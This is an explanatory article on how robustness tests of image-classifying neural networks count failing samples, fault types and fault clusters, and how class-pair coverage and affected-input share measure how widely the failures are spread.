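# Fault count and fault coverage as measures in neural network robustness testing

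## What a robustness test does and what it calls a fault

A robustness test of a neural network takes inputs that the network already gets right, changes each one slightly, and checks whether the answers stay the same. The fault count is the number of wrong answers the test finds. Fault coverage describes how widely those wrong answers are spread, either across the tested inputs or across the kinds of mistake. Both terms have older uses in software and hardware engineering, and robustness researchers have changed their meanings, so a reported figure means little without its definition.

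A robustness test is useful even when a network's ordinary accuracy, the share of unseen inputs it classifies correctly, is already known. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) shows a photograph of a tractor that the image network ResNet50 recognises. After a small change to the pixel values, ResNet50 classifies the tractor as a custard apple.

### The robustness claim

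A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. It takes in an image as a list of pixel values and computes one number for each class. The class with the largest number is the network's answer (Downing 2023, *Quantitative Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*). This answer is usually written $\mathrm{argmax}(N(X))$, where $N$ is the network, $X$ is the input, and argmax means the position of the largest entry. The test result depends only on this class, so if a perturbation lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.51 and no other class overtakes it, the test records nothing.

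The tester picks an input that the network classifies correctly, the seed input, and marks out a perturbation region around it: the set of changed versions on which the network ought to keep its answer. Choosing the region is a judgement about meaning, since it should hold only changes that a human observer would ignore. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, give the example of a picture of a car, which should still count as a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. More often the region is a ball, meaning everything within some distance $r$ of the seed input. Downing and Bultan write the resulting robustness claim as

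$$R(N, X, r) \equiv \forall X' \in S_{X,r} :\ \mathrm{argmax}(N(X')) = \mathrm{argmax}(N(X))$$

Here $S_{X,r}$ is the ball of radius $r$ centred on the seed input $X$, and $\forall$ means "for every". The claim is that every point in the ball gets the same class as the correctly classified input $X$, so a single exception makes it false.

The claim concerns one seed input at a time, so researchers call the property local robustness. To learn about the network as a whole, a tester repeats the claim for a set of seed inputs. However, no useful network could satisfy it at every input. Wang and colleagues relate the argument that a network that assigns more than one class has a border between classes and that, for any radius, an input close enough to that border has points of another class within that radius. The claim is therefore an expectation that the tester sets by choosing the seed inputs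 and keeping $r$ small.

### Two ways to measure distance

"Within radius $r$" has a meaning only once the tester specifies how to measure the distance between two images. Most robustness work uses one of two measures. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The L-infinity distance (written $L_\infty$) is the largest change in any single pixel.

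For example, an image might have three grey pixels with values (100, 150, 200) on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the test might use a radius of 5.

| Perturbed image | Change per pixel | L2 distance | L-infinity distance | Inside a region of radius 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (103, 154, 200) | 3, 4, 0 | 5 | 4 | Under both rules |
| (104, 154, 204) | 4, 4, 4 | 6.93 | 4 | Under L-infinity only |
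| (106, 150, 200) | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | Under neither |

The L2 region is a sphere, and the L-infinity region is a cube that encloses it. If pixels take whole-number values, the cube holds 1,331 different images and the sphere 515. The gap widens quickly as images grow. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, changing every pixel by $r$ gives an image that is still inside the L-infinity region but at an L2 distance of $28r$. An L2 test at radius 3 therefore searches a far smaller space than an L-infinity test at the same radius. The pixel scale also matters. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a radius of 5 covers every possible three-pixel image.

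Neither L2 nor L-infinity has become the standard distance. Downing and Bultan use L2 in their 2025 paper because it is common in the work they compare themselves with, while *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses L-infinity, as is customary among verification researchers. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which networks defended against attacks under one distance remained vulnerable to attacks under another, and they conclude that an assessment needs more than one distance. A result under L2 therefore may not hold under other distances.

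### Failures, faults and failing samples

A sample is one perturbed input that the tester draws from a perturbation region and runs through the network. It is a failing sample if the network gives it a different class from its seed input:

$$X' \in S_{X,r} \ \wedge\ \mathrm{argmax}(N(X')) \neq \mathrm{argmax}(N(X))$$

The test compares the network's output for each perturbed image with the class of the seed input. Nobody relabels the perturbed images, so the test can check thousands of samples automatically. But if the region around the seed is too large, some failing samples will not be mistakes, because the perturbed image now belongs to a different class.

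Downing and Bultan call a failing sample a fault, and many robustness papers do something similar. This usage differs from the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set down in 2004. Their paper, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

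Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a programmer has typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". If a customer is charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50, that is a failure. The fault is the wrong comparison in the code, which causes no failures unless someone orders for exactly £50. A thousand such orders would produce a thousand failures, all from the same fault.

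In this usage, a failing sample shows a failure, and the fault that caused it would have to be in the network's weights or training data. Some AI researchers keep to this older sense. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure. In *CAFD*, a paper on choosing test inputs, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) treat wrong predictions as failures and estimate the number of faults by clustering failing inputs that have similar features. They call it "highly misleading" to compare testing methods by failure rates, since many inputs may fail for the same reason.

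Papers disagree about whether a wrong prediction means that a network has a fault. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that it does, although nobody can point to the fault as a programmer points to a faulty statement. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a misclassification need not imply a bug, because no trained network is guaranteed to be completely accurate. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a method for repairing networks, leaves the question open and uses the word "fault" "for the sake of convenience". It distinguishes faults in code, which people introduce, from misbehaviour in a network, which emerges from training and which developers expect to some extent.

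The dispute does not invalidate the fault count, which describes the network's behaviour whatever the causes of the failures turn out to be. The count is the number of failing samples, but it is not the number of things to repair, since five hundred failing samples might come from one weakness in the network or from fifty.

### Why a yes or no is not enough

The oldest way to examine a robustness claim is to try to prove it. A program called a verifier takes a network, a seed input and a radius, and tries to settle the claim. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: a proof that the claim holds, a counterexample, or an inconclusive outcome. A proof is valuable because no amount of sampling can match it, and it gives much more information than a counterexample.

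Downing and Bultan (2023) argue in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis* that if two networks both have a counterexample in the same perturbation region, both are judged "not robust", which gives no reason to prefer either. This will be the normal case in many applications. Rain can always become heavy enough to hide lane markings from a self-driving car, as it can from a human driver, so a buyer already knows that every candidate network will fail somewhere and needs to know which one fails less.

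One remedy keeps the yes/no method and varies the radius. By finding the radius at which the verdict flips from robust to not robust, a verifier can estimate the distance to the nearest failing point, which the literature calls the minimum adversarial distortion. Downing and Bultan answer with a drawing of two perturbation regions. The nearest failing point lies at a very similar distance from the centre in both, but one region contains many more failing points than the other. The nearest-failure distance would rate the two regions as near equals. To separate them, the two researchers use a ratio, which they call quantitative robustness:

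$$R = \frac{|\text{RobustSet}|}{|\text{PerturbRegion}|}$$

The ratio is the number of points in the region that keep the seed input's class, divided by the total number of points in the region. The 2023 region sets a separate limit on the change in each pixel, so it becomes the L-infinity cube when all the limits are equal. In an invented example using the earlier cube of 1,331 three-pixel images, network A misclassifies 13 images and network B misclassifies 400. The closest misclassified image is 4 away from the seed input in both cases, so the two networks get the same yes/no verdict and the same distance, but the ratio is 0.99 for A and 0.70 for B.

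The ratio gives every point in the region the same weight. It equals the chance of a wrong answer in use only if real disturbances are spread evenly over the region, and camera noise or rain may not be. Wang and colleagues likewise note that the accuracy of probabilistic robustness measures in general depends on proper assumptions about how perturbations are distributed. Downing and Bultan hold that a network with more failing points in a region is more prone to attack. That is reasonable for an attacker who tries a limited number of points blindly, but much less so for one with a good search method, who needs only a single failing point. For the second attacker, the older yes/no question of whether the region contains any failing point is still the right one.

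Yes/no verdicts can rank networks if they cover many inputs. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines a network's robustness over a dataset as the share of inputs proved robust, for verifiers that always reach a definite answer. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends verifying groups of inputs in this way to compare two networks faithfully. The verdicts are no use for ranking when both networks fail on a single seed input, or on nearly every input in a dataset. The share also ignores how densely the failures lie inside each region. Verifiers that always reach an answer have exponentially growing running times, and faster ones fail to certify some inputs that are robust.

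Counting every failing point is even harder. If each pixel in a 28 by 28 mid-grey image can change by up to 5, the number of possible variants has 817 digits. Downing built a tool that counts failing points exactly by reasoning about the network's arithmetic, and tested it on networks with 20 to 70 internal nodes. For anything large, testers estimate the count from samples. If no sample fails, the region may have no failing points, or it may have a few that the sampling missed.

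### Three things called coverage

Testers use fault coverage to show where failures lie, since a fault count, exact or estimated, does not show this. The term can refer to either of two quantities. The affected-input share is the proportion of seed inputs with at least one failing sample, and the class-pair coverage is the number of distinct confusions (such as "7 read as 1") found during the test. Downing and Bultan use "fault coverage" to mean class-pair coverage.

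*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's internal units that the test inputs activate. It measures how much of the network the test exercised, so it can be high even when nothing has failed. In hardware testing, fault coverage is the share of modelled defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, that a test detects. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) applies fault coverage in this sense to the chips that run neural networks.

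### What the tester has to settle

Before reporting any of these numbers, the tester must decide whether to count every failing sample or groups of failing samples that seem to share a cause, and whether to measure their spread over seed inputs or over pairs of classes. The tester must also decide how to sample the region, because drawing samples evenly gives a different count from searching for failures. Other choices are when to stop sampling and how to interpret a run that finds no failures. If the purpose is to choose between two networks, the tester must also decide which seed inputs, radius and testing effort they have to share so that the difference between their counts reflects a difference between the networks.

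## Deciding what counts as one fault

A tester can count a network's failures in three units. The finest is the individual failing sample. A fault type is an ordered pair of expected and predicted classes, such as "7 read as 1", and includes every failing sample with that pair. A fault cluster is a group of failing inputs with similar features, which testers treat as an estimate of one underlying cause. Neither types nor clusters are always the coarser unit, because one type can spread over several clusters and one cluster can contain several types. The choice of unit changes the total and can reverse the ranking of two testing methods.

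### Failing samples

Downing and Bultan count failing samples:

$$\text{fault count} \equiv \sum_{X' \in T} \big[\,X' \in S_{X,r} \ \wedge\ \mathrm{argmax}(N(X')) \neq \mathrm{argmax}(N(X))\,\big]$$

$T$ is the set of samples the tester has drawn, and each sample $X'$ comes from the perturbation region of a seed input $X$. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if false, so the sum counts the failing samples.

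A set has no duplicates, so in principle the formula counts only distinct failures. In practice, exact duplicates almost never occur. MuL2, Downing and Bultan's tool, draws a random number for every pixel and then scales the whole list of changes to the chosen radius, so the chance of drawing the same list twice is practically zero. Rounding the pixels to whole numbers would not change this for images of realistic size, because there would still be too many possible variants (the number has 817 digits in the earlier example). Two failing samples can therefore look identical and still count as two faults.

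If every failing sample counts as one fault, the count grows with the number of samples. When a share $p$ of the samples fail, a test with $n$ samples finds about $np$ faults. Downing and Bultan chose radii at which only around 2% of samples failed. At that rate, 100,000 samples give a fault count of about 2,000, and a million samples give about 20,000 for the same network. Dividing the count by $n$ removes this effect and gives an estimate of $p$, the share of the sampled region where the network fails.

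Downing and Bultan's test on Chinese road signs shows why a count of failing samples is a poor guide to repairs. The network sorts signs into 58 classes, and MuL2 found 390 samples in which the network misread class 34, an exclamation mark, as class 35, a crosswalk. The count shows that this confusion is easy to trigger under the test's settings, but a developer could not tell from it whether there is one problem to correct or several.

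Other testing tools count faults in different units, though this is not always obvious. DeepConcolic reports a fault when two nearby samples get different classes, so its unit is a pair of samples. DeepRover, which searches for successful attacks, normally drops a seed input once it has found one failing sample near it, so its fault count cannot exceed the number of seed inputs. To compare DeepRover with MuL2, Downing and Bultan had to run DeepRover in a loop that could return to the same seed input.

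### Fault types

Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, take their definition of a fault type from earlier work by Gao and colleagues:

$$\text{Fault\_Type}(x) = (\text{Label}^*(x) \rightarrow \text{Label}(x))$$

$\text{Label}^*(x)$ is the correct class of the input $x$, and $\text{Label}(x)$ is the class that the network predicts. In a robustness test, the correct class is the class of the seed input. The order of the two classes matters, so "7 read as 1" and "1 read as 7" are separate types. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ possible types: 90 for the ten digits, 3,306 for the 58 road signs and 999,000 for a network with 1,000 classes.

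Counting types instead of failing samples gives much smaller totals. In two hours of testing with its best-performing settings, MuL2 found 10,798 failing samples of only 56 types for LeNet1, a small digit-recognition network. For ResNet50, which has 1,000 classes, it found 1,310 failing samples of 132 types. The number of types found is the class-pair coverage, which the next section examines as a measure of spread.

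Rahman and Eisty used fault types to compare methods of test prioritisation. These methods put test images in order so that the ones most likely to reveal faults come first, which saves effort when each test is expensive. The two researchers perturbed images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They used two standard attacks, FGSM and JSMA, which work out from the network's own derivatives which pixel changes will do most damage. They then judged each method partly by its fault detection rate:

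$$FDR(S) = \frac{|F_S|}{\min(|S|, |F|)}$$

$S$ is the selected test set, $|F_S|$ is the number of faults it reveals, and $|F|$ is the number of faults that the full collection of test inputs reveals. The denominator is the largest number of faults the set could reveal if each input reveals at most one. If the full collection reveals 50 faults, a set of 20 images therefore gets a perfect score by revealing 20. The formula works with any unit of fault, so a fault detection rate is ambiguous unless the tester says what $F$ contains. Rahman and Eisty introduce fault types only for a separate measure of diversity, so their fault detection rate appears to count misclassified images.

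The methods ranked differently on the two measures. Rahman and Eisty's own method trains a small copy of the network, makes many random alterations to the copy, and prioritises images whose predicted class changes under many of them. On MNIST images perturbed with FGSM and tested on a ResNet-20 network, it had a fault detection rate of 0.95 but scored 0.39 for covering fault types, where 1 would mean finding new types as fast as possible. Kernel density estimation, which prioritises images unlike the training data, had a fault detection rate of 0.18 and a type score of 0.95. The same reversal occurred in ten of the twelve comparisons on MNIST.

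A few published values are greater than 1, though neither measure should exceed 1. In one Fashion-MNIST comparison, random selection has a fault detection rate of 1.0579. Small differences in these results are therefore not very reliable, but an error of that size would not explain a gap between 0.18 and 0.95.

Counting fault types requires no settings, so two testers with the same failing samples will always get the same count. But a fault type records only which mistake the network made. A network might read some sevens as ones because the top stroke is short and others because the whole digit leans, and both kinds of failure would belong to the same type.

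### Fault clusters

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* sets out a way to estimate the number of causes by grouping similar failures. The researchers built it for ordinary, unperturbed images that a network misclassifies. It has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its training images and its test images, and collect every image that it misclassifies. The training images are there to give the later steps more failures to work with.
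2. Describe each of these images with numbers. The researchers pass the image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on a large collection of photographs, and record 512 values from its later layers. These values reflect such things as shapes and colours. After rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1, they add the image's correct class and the class that the tested network predicted, which makes 514 values.
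3. Compress the 514 values into a shorter list with a program called UMAP, which tries to keep similar images close together. Points in a space with hundreds of dimensions lie so far apart that clustering programs have trouble finding groups.
4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, a program that treats each dense region as a cluster. It labels isolated points as noise, and the researchers discard them.
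5. Check the clusters and adjust the settings. The researchers compared settings with two scores, the Silhouette score and DBCV, which run from −1 to 1 and are higher when clusters are compact and well separated. They also inspected charts of the feature values to see whether images in the same cluster shared a pattern.

The researchers applied the method to six network-dataset pairs, each with ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of objects and animals, and SVHN contains images of house numbers from Google Street View.

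| Network and dataset | Misclassified test images | Test images discarded as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

In five of the six cases there are more clusters than the 90 possible fault types, so at least one type must span more than one cluster. More failures also do not always mean more clusters. Across training and test images, LeNet-5 misclassified 9,270 images on MNIST and ResNet20 misclassified 3,575 on CIFAR-10, but the LeNet-5 failures formed fewer than half as many clusters as the ResNet20 failures.

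The noise made up between 3% and 9% of the misclassified test images. The researchers reason that discarding it makes the number of clusters underestimate the number of faults, because rare faults may produce too few failures to form a cluster. That is true only if each cause produces a single cluster. If the program splits one cause into three clusters, the count may be too high.

### Whether a cluster has a single cause

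A weakness of counting clusters is that the result depends on choices the tester makes. Changing the feature extractor might change which images count as similar. Raising the minimum cluster size would reclassify some small clusters as noise and lower the count, even though the network had not changed. The class labels also cause problems because each occupies a single numeric column, and this encoding places some classes closer together than others for reasons unrelated to the images. High Silhouette and DBCV scores show that the clusters are cohesive and well separated, but the network can still fail on similar images for different reasons.

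The researchers responded with a retraining experiment. If a network misclassifies the images in a cluster for the same reason, training it on some of them should also correct the others. They took the ten largest clusters for each of the two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original training set plus a random 85% of the cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this five times per cluster and averaged the results. The clusters contain only misclassified images, so the original networks' accuracy on them was zero.

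After retraining, ResNet20 correctly classified 69% of the held-out images on average, ranging from 56.5% to 78.4% across the ten clusters. The 12-layer network ranged from 55% to 80%. The paper gives its average as 66.64%, but the ten published figures average 64.64%. To test whether different clusters have different causes, the researchers also ran each retrained network on all the other clusters. Average accuracy on those clusters was much lower, at 27.74% for the 12-layer network and 29.80% for ResNet20.

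Retraining on one cluster helps that cluster far more than the others, which is good evidence that the clusters are not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that each cluster has a single cause. Networks tend to improve on images that resemble their new training images, so any compact group of similar images might show the same effect. A stricter experiment would compare each cluster with an equally large group of failures of the same fault type, chosen without clustering. If retraining on that group worked equally well, the clusters would add no information beyond the class labels.

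The gains on the other clusters also have two possible explanations. The researchers suggest that correcting one fault partly corrects related ones, but retraining alone may have changed the network's answer on a good share of borderline images. The second explanation would fit the results for the 12-layer network, where the average gain stayed between 27.06% and 28.60% whichever cluster they added. But averages over so many clusters could hide real links between particular pairs, so these figures cannot settle which explanation is right. Comparing the results with those of a control network retrained on the original training set alone would help.

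Small clusters remain untested because they had too few images to split. The experiment covered 20 of the 364 clusters found for the two networks, and both networks used the same dataset. The researchers acknowledge that their validation is indirect and that there is no direct way to check the accuracy of the estimated fault count.

### What the clusters showed about coverage

The researchers used the clusters mainly to find out which properties of a test set predict how many faults it reveals. They drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and counted the clusters represented in each set. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this count and several measures of the test set. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical orders.

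Geometric diversity, which is higher when the images in a test set have more varied features, had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of clusters in all 30 combinations of network, dataset and test-set size. Neuron coverage did so in only two, both for LeNet-5 on MNIST. The researchers tested seven coverage measures based on the network's internal activity and found significant positive correlations in 18 of 210 cases. Chance alone would produce about five at their significance threshold. These measures may therefore have some connection with faults, but a tester could not rely on it.

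The correlations for diversity were consistent but modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 on MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST and for the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. Even the strongest accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the rankings, so a more diverse test set can easily cover fewer clusters than a less diverse one.

Another risk is circularity, because the researchers used VGG-16 features both to calculate diversity and to form the clusters. Images spread widely through a feature space might fall into more of its clusters, whatever caused the failures. The coverage measures had no such advantage because they are calculated from the tested network.

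The researchers also checked whether diverse test sets find more fault clusters merely because they cover more kinds of image. They clustered all the test images, including those that the networks classified correctly, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these general clusters in a test set and the number of fault clusters. This makes that explanation less likely, but the check still used the same features. Repeating the study with clusters from a different feature extractor would be a stronger test.

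### Later uses of the method

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, used fault clusters to judge methods of choosing which images to label. People often have to label test images by hand, so a tester with a large unlabelled collection wants a small selection that will reveal many different faults. DeepGD searches for a selection that does well on two scores. One is geometric diversity. The other is the average Gini score, which measures how uncertain the network is about an image:

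$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} P_{x_i}^2$$

$P_{x_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$, and $m$ is the number of classes. If the network gives one class a probability of 1, the score is 0. If it gives ten classes a probability of 0.1 each, the score is 0.9. Images with high scores are more likely to be misclassified, but a selection based only on uncertainty could contain many near-copies of the same failure. These near-copies would raise a count of misclassified images but not a count of clusters.

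The team compared DeepGD with nine other methods on five networks and four datasets. It was consistently the best at revealing fault clusters, beating the second-best method by up to 4 percentage points. Excluding random selection, it beat the worst of the methods that, like DeepGD, need no access to the network's internals by up to 14 points. Circularity is a greater concern here because DeepGD maximises diversity in VGG-16 features and the clusters come from the same kind of features. This could partly explain a 4-point lead. The team also found that DeepGD's selections were the most useful for retraining, a result that does not depend on how faults are counted.

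*CAFD*, by Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, still estimated faults by clustering in 2026. This is not independent confirmation of the approach, because Briand is an author of all three papers.

### Clustering perturbed inputs

The evidence so far concerns natural mistakes, which are unperturbed images that a network gets wrong. The researchers behind the clustering method chose these because they regard adversarial inputs as "mostly unrealistic" and as a test of robustness rather than accuracy. Their retraining results therefore do not show that failures on perturbed images in the same cluster share a cause. Rahman and Eisty tested perturbed images, but they grouped the failures by type.

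If a tester puts the output of a robustness test straight into the clustering program, the number of clusters could easily be close to the number of affected seed inputs. MuL2 found its 10,798 failing samples for LeNet1 around 1,000 seed inputs, an average of more than ten per seed. All the failing samples around one seed are versions of the same image, so their features will probably be very similar, and the program could group them into one cluster.

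The retraining experiment would also become too easy. If 85% of a cluster is used for training and the held-out images are near-copies of the training images, the network can do well on the held-out images without learning anything that applies to other seeds.

A tester could reduce both problems by keeping only one failing sample for each combination of seed input and wrong class, then clustering the samples that remain. In the retraining experiment, all samples from the same seed should go together into either the training set or the test set. These changes would make the method more suitable for robustness tests, but its clusters would still need their own validation.

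### Choosing a count

An invented example shows how the three counts can differ. A tester draws 15,000 samples around a set of handwritten digits, and 300 of them fail. The failures belong to five fault types, but a clustering program divides them into eight clusters. For simplicity, the program discards nothing as noise and no cluster contains more than one type.

| Fault type | Failing samples | Clusters |
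|---|---|---|
| 7 read as 1 | 140 | 3 |
| 4 read as 9 | 80 | 2 |
| 3 read as 5 | 50 | 1 |
| 9 read as 4 | 20 | 1 |
| 8 read as 3 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **300** | **8** |

If the tester draws another 15,000 samples in the same way, the fault count will rise to about 600. The other two totals may not change, although a longer test could still reveal a rare type or cluster.

Suppose the largest cluster contains 90 sevens with a short top stroke, and a developer retrains the network until it classifies all of them correctly. If nothing else changes, the fault count falls from 300 to 210 and the number of clusters falls from eight to seven. The number of types stays at five, because the network still classifies some other sevens as ones.

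Whether faults are counted by cluster or by type also affects the fault detection rate. If a test set has six failing samples, with four covering all three clusters of "7 read as 1" and two from the one cluster of "3 read as 5", it reveals four of the eight clusters. Six samples can reveal at most six clusters, so the rate is 4/6, or 0.67. Counted by type, the same test set reveals two of the five types, a rate of 0.40.

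The number of failing samples is the right count for estimating how much of the perturbation region fails. It should appear with the number of samples drawn, as in "300 out of 15,000", because 300 alone could describe a very good network or a very bad one. This is also the most direct figure for comparing two networks, provided the tester samples both the same way.

Fault types are more useful when some mistakes matter more than others. A self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign is in more danger than one that confuses two speed limits, but a total of failing samples would not distinguish these mistakes. The tester should list the types and give the number of failing samples for each, since a type that occurred once and a type that occurred 140 times both add one to the count of types.

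Clusters are the best choice for planning repairs or comparing ways of selecting test inputs, where finding the same weakness repeatedly wastes effort. Because the count depends on the method, the tester should report the feature extractor, the clustering settings and the number of failures discarded as noise. Repeating the clustering with slightly different settings is a useful check. If eight clusters become seven or nine, the estimate is reasonably stable, but if they become three or twenty, the tester has learned little about the number of causes.

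## Measuring how widely faults are spread, and why a count alone misleads

A fault count doesn't show where the failures are, whichever unit the tester uses. Three hundred failing samples might all surround one odd image or be spread around hundreds of ordinary ones. The two measures of this spread, affected-input share and class-pair coverage, are both called "fault coverage". A fault coverage of 40 could therefore mean that 40% of the seed inputs have a failing sample or that the test found 40 kinds of confusion between classes.

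### The affected-input share

If $I$ is the set of seed inputs and $T_X$ is the set of samples drawn around the seed input $X$, then

$$\text{affected-input share} = \frac{\big|\{X \in I :\ \exists X' \in T_X,\ \mathrm{argmax}(N(X')) \neq \mathrm{argmax}(N(X))\}\big|}{|I|}$$

A seed image counts once toward the share of seeds with failures, whether it has one failing sample or a hundred. Finding more failures around an image that already has one therefore raises the fault count but leaves the share unchanged.

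Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, introduced the idea under the name adversarial frequency. They start from the pointwise robustness $\rho(f, x)$, which is the L-infinity distance from an input $x$ to the nearest point that the network $f$ puts in a different class. The adversarial frequency at radius $\epsilon$ is the chance that a randomly drawn input has such a point within that radius:

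$$\phi(f, \epsilon) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\rho(f, x) \leq \epsilon]$$

The inputs come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A tester estimates the frequency as the fraction of test inputs with $\rho \leq \epsilon$.

The adversarial frequency depends on all the failing points that exist, whereas the affected-input share depends only on those that the test found. Since the test may not find them all, the share is a lower bound on the true frequency for the same seeds and region. The formal definition of adversarial frequency also includes inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, but the affected-input share excludes them.

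Most recent papers report robust accuracy, which Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define as the fraction of samples that a network still classifies correctly under any perturbation up to a given size. If $a$ is the network's ordinary accuracy and $s$ is the true share of correctly classified inputs with a failing point in their region, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = a\,(1 - s)$$

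A network with 98% accuracy and an affected share of 10% has a robust accuracy of 88.2%, and so does a network with 90% accuracy and an affected share of 2%. The second network makes more ordinary mistakes, but its correct answers are much more stable. Robust accuracy alone does not distinguish the two networks, so a tester who reports it should also give the ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial accuracy sounds like the same measure as fault coverage but can have a different denominator. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness metric, calculates it as one minus the fraction of adversarial samples that cause errors. If the tester draws one sample per seed, the result is the share of seeds whose sample did not fail. If the tester draws hundreds per seed, the result is the share of all samples that did not fail, which doesn't show how many seeds the failures came from.

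### The robustness confusion matrix

Class-pair coverage comes from a robustness confusion matrix, a table with one row and one column for each class. For each sample, the tester adds one to the cell in the row for the seed input's class and the column for the class the network predicted. Samples that keep their class are counted on the diagonal, and failing samples are counted off it. Downing and Bultan swap the rows and columns, which does not change the number of filled cells.

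Suppose a network sorts pictures of vehicles into four classes. The tester picks 25 correctly classified pictures from each class and draws 200 samples around each picture, which makes 20,000 samples. For a network called B, the matrix might look like this:

| Expected class | Read as car | Read as van | Read as bus | Read as truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,900 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Van | 50 | 4,920 | 20 | 10 |
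| Bus | 0 | 15 | 4,930 | 55 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 50 | 4,950 |

The off-diagonal cells add up to 300, which is the fault count. Nine of them are not zero, so the class-pair coverage is 9. Downing and Bultan write the calculation as

$$\text{fault coverage} \equiv \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big[\, i \neq j \ \wedge\ C^T_{i,j} \neq 0 \,\big]$$

The matrix $C^T$ is built from the test set $T$, and the brackets again equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. With $K$ classes, the matrix has $K^2$ cells. Excluding the $K$ diagonal cells leaves a maximum of $K(K-1)$, which is 12 for the four vehicles.

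The maximum number of fault types depends on $K$, so raw counts cannot be compared across tasks. MuL2 found 56 fault types for LeNet1, which is 62% of the 90 possible with ten digits. It found 132 for ResNet50, which makes that model's failures look more varied, but these are about 0.013% of the 999,000 possible with 1,000 classes.

Dividing by the maximum does not fully solve the problem either. The ResNet50 test produced 1,310 failing samples, and each can fill at most one cell, so the test could not have reached 0.2% of the maximum.

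The seed inputs also limit coverage. A failing sample lies in the row of its seed's class, so if the seeds come from only $k$ of the $K$ classes, the coverage cannot exceed $k(K-1)$. A digit test that uses only fours and sevens can find at most 18 fault types, however badly the network handles the other digits. The tester should report how many seeds came from each class and use $k(K-1)$ as the maximum.

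Class-pair coverage also changes with the radius. Downing and Bultan compared MuL2 and DeepHunter, a tool that finds misclassifications by altering images, on LeNet5 with the same ten seed images. Raising MuL2's radius from 9 to 9.5 moved its coverage from below DeepHunter's to above it, so a claim that one tool finds more varied faults than another can depend on a small change in radius.

### Three networks with misleading totals

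Two more invented networks, A and C, help show what each measure misses. They were tested on the same 100 pictures as network B, whose matrix appears above, with the same number of samples. Network A has 300 failing samples around only three seeds, all pictures of cars that it misclassifies as vans. Network B also has 300 failing samples, but they surround 60 seeds. Network C has 60 failing samples, one around each of 60 seeds, and they belong to nine fault types.

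| Network | Failing samples | Affected-input share | Class-pair coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 of 20,000 | 3% | 1 of 12 |
| B | 300 of 20,000 | 60% | 9 of 12 |
| C | 60 of 20,000 | 60% | 9 of 12 |

The fault count does not distinguish A from B, although B fails on around twenty times as many pictures. The affected-input share and the class-pair coverage both distinguish A from B, but each is the same for B and C, although B has five times as many failing samples as C. A tester needs the count and at least one measure of spread to tell all three networks apart.

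A developer repairing network A should first look at the three pictures. Their labels may be wrong, or the radius may be large enough that a person would also call the altered cars vans. If they are ordinary cars that share some feature, such as a high roof, training on more cars like them might remove all 300 failures.

That approach would do little for network B, where failures affect most of the pictures and involve nearly all the classes. Training on perturbed pictures from every class would be a more sensible first step.

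Network C needs the same broad treatment, but the urgency depends on how it is used. Each affected picture failed on one sample in 200, so random disturbances would seldom cause a mistake. However, an attacker with a good search method might fool C almost as easily as B.

C's affected-input share is also less certain than B's. If one point in 200 fails in a region, there is a 37% chance that 200 random samples will include no failures. With B's average of five failures per affected seed, that chance is below 1%. Repeating the test could therefore give a noticeably different list of affected seeds for C.

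B is no better than A or C on any of the three measures. Choosing between A and C is harder, because A fails five times as often as C but only on a few pictures. The same difficulty can arise with real networks. For example, ResNet50 and Inception-V3 rank in opposite orders on fault count and class-pair coverage.

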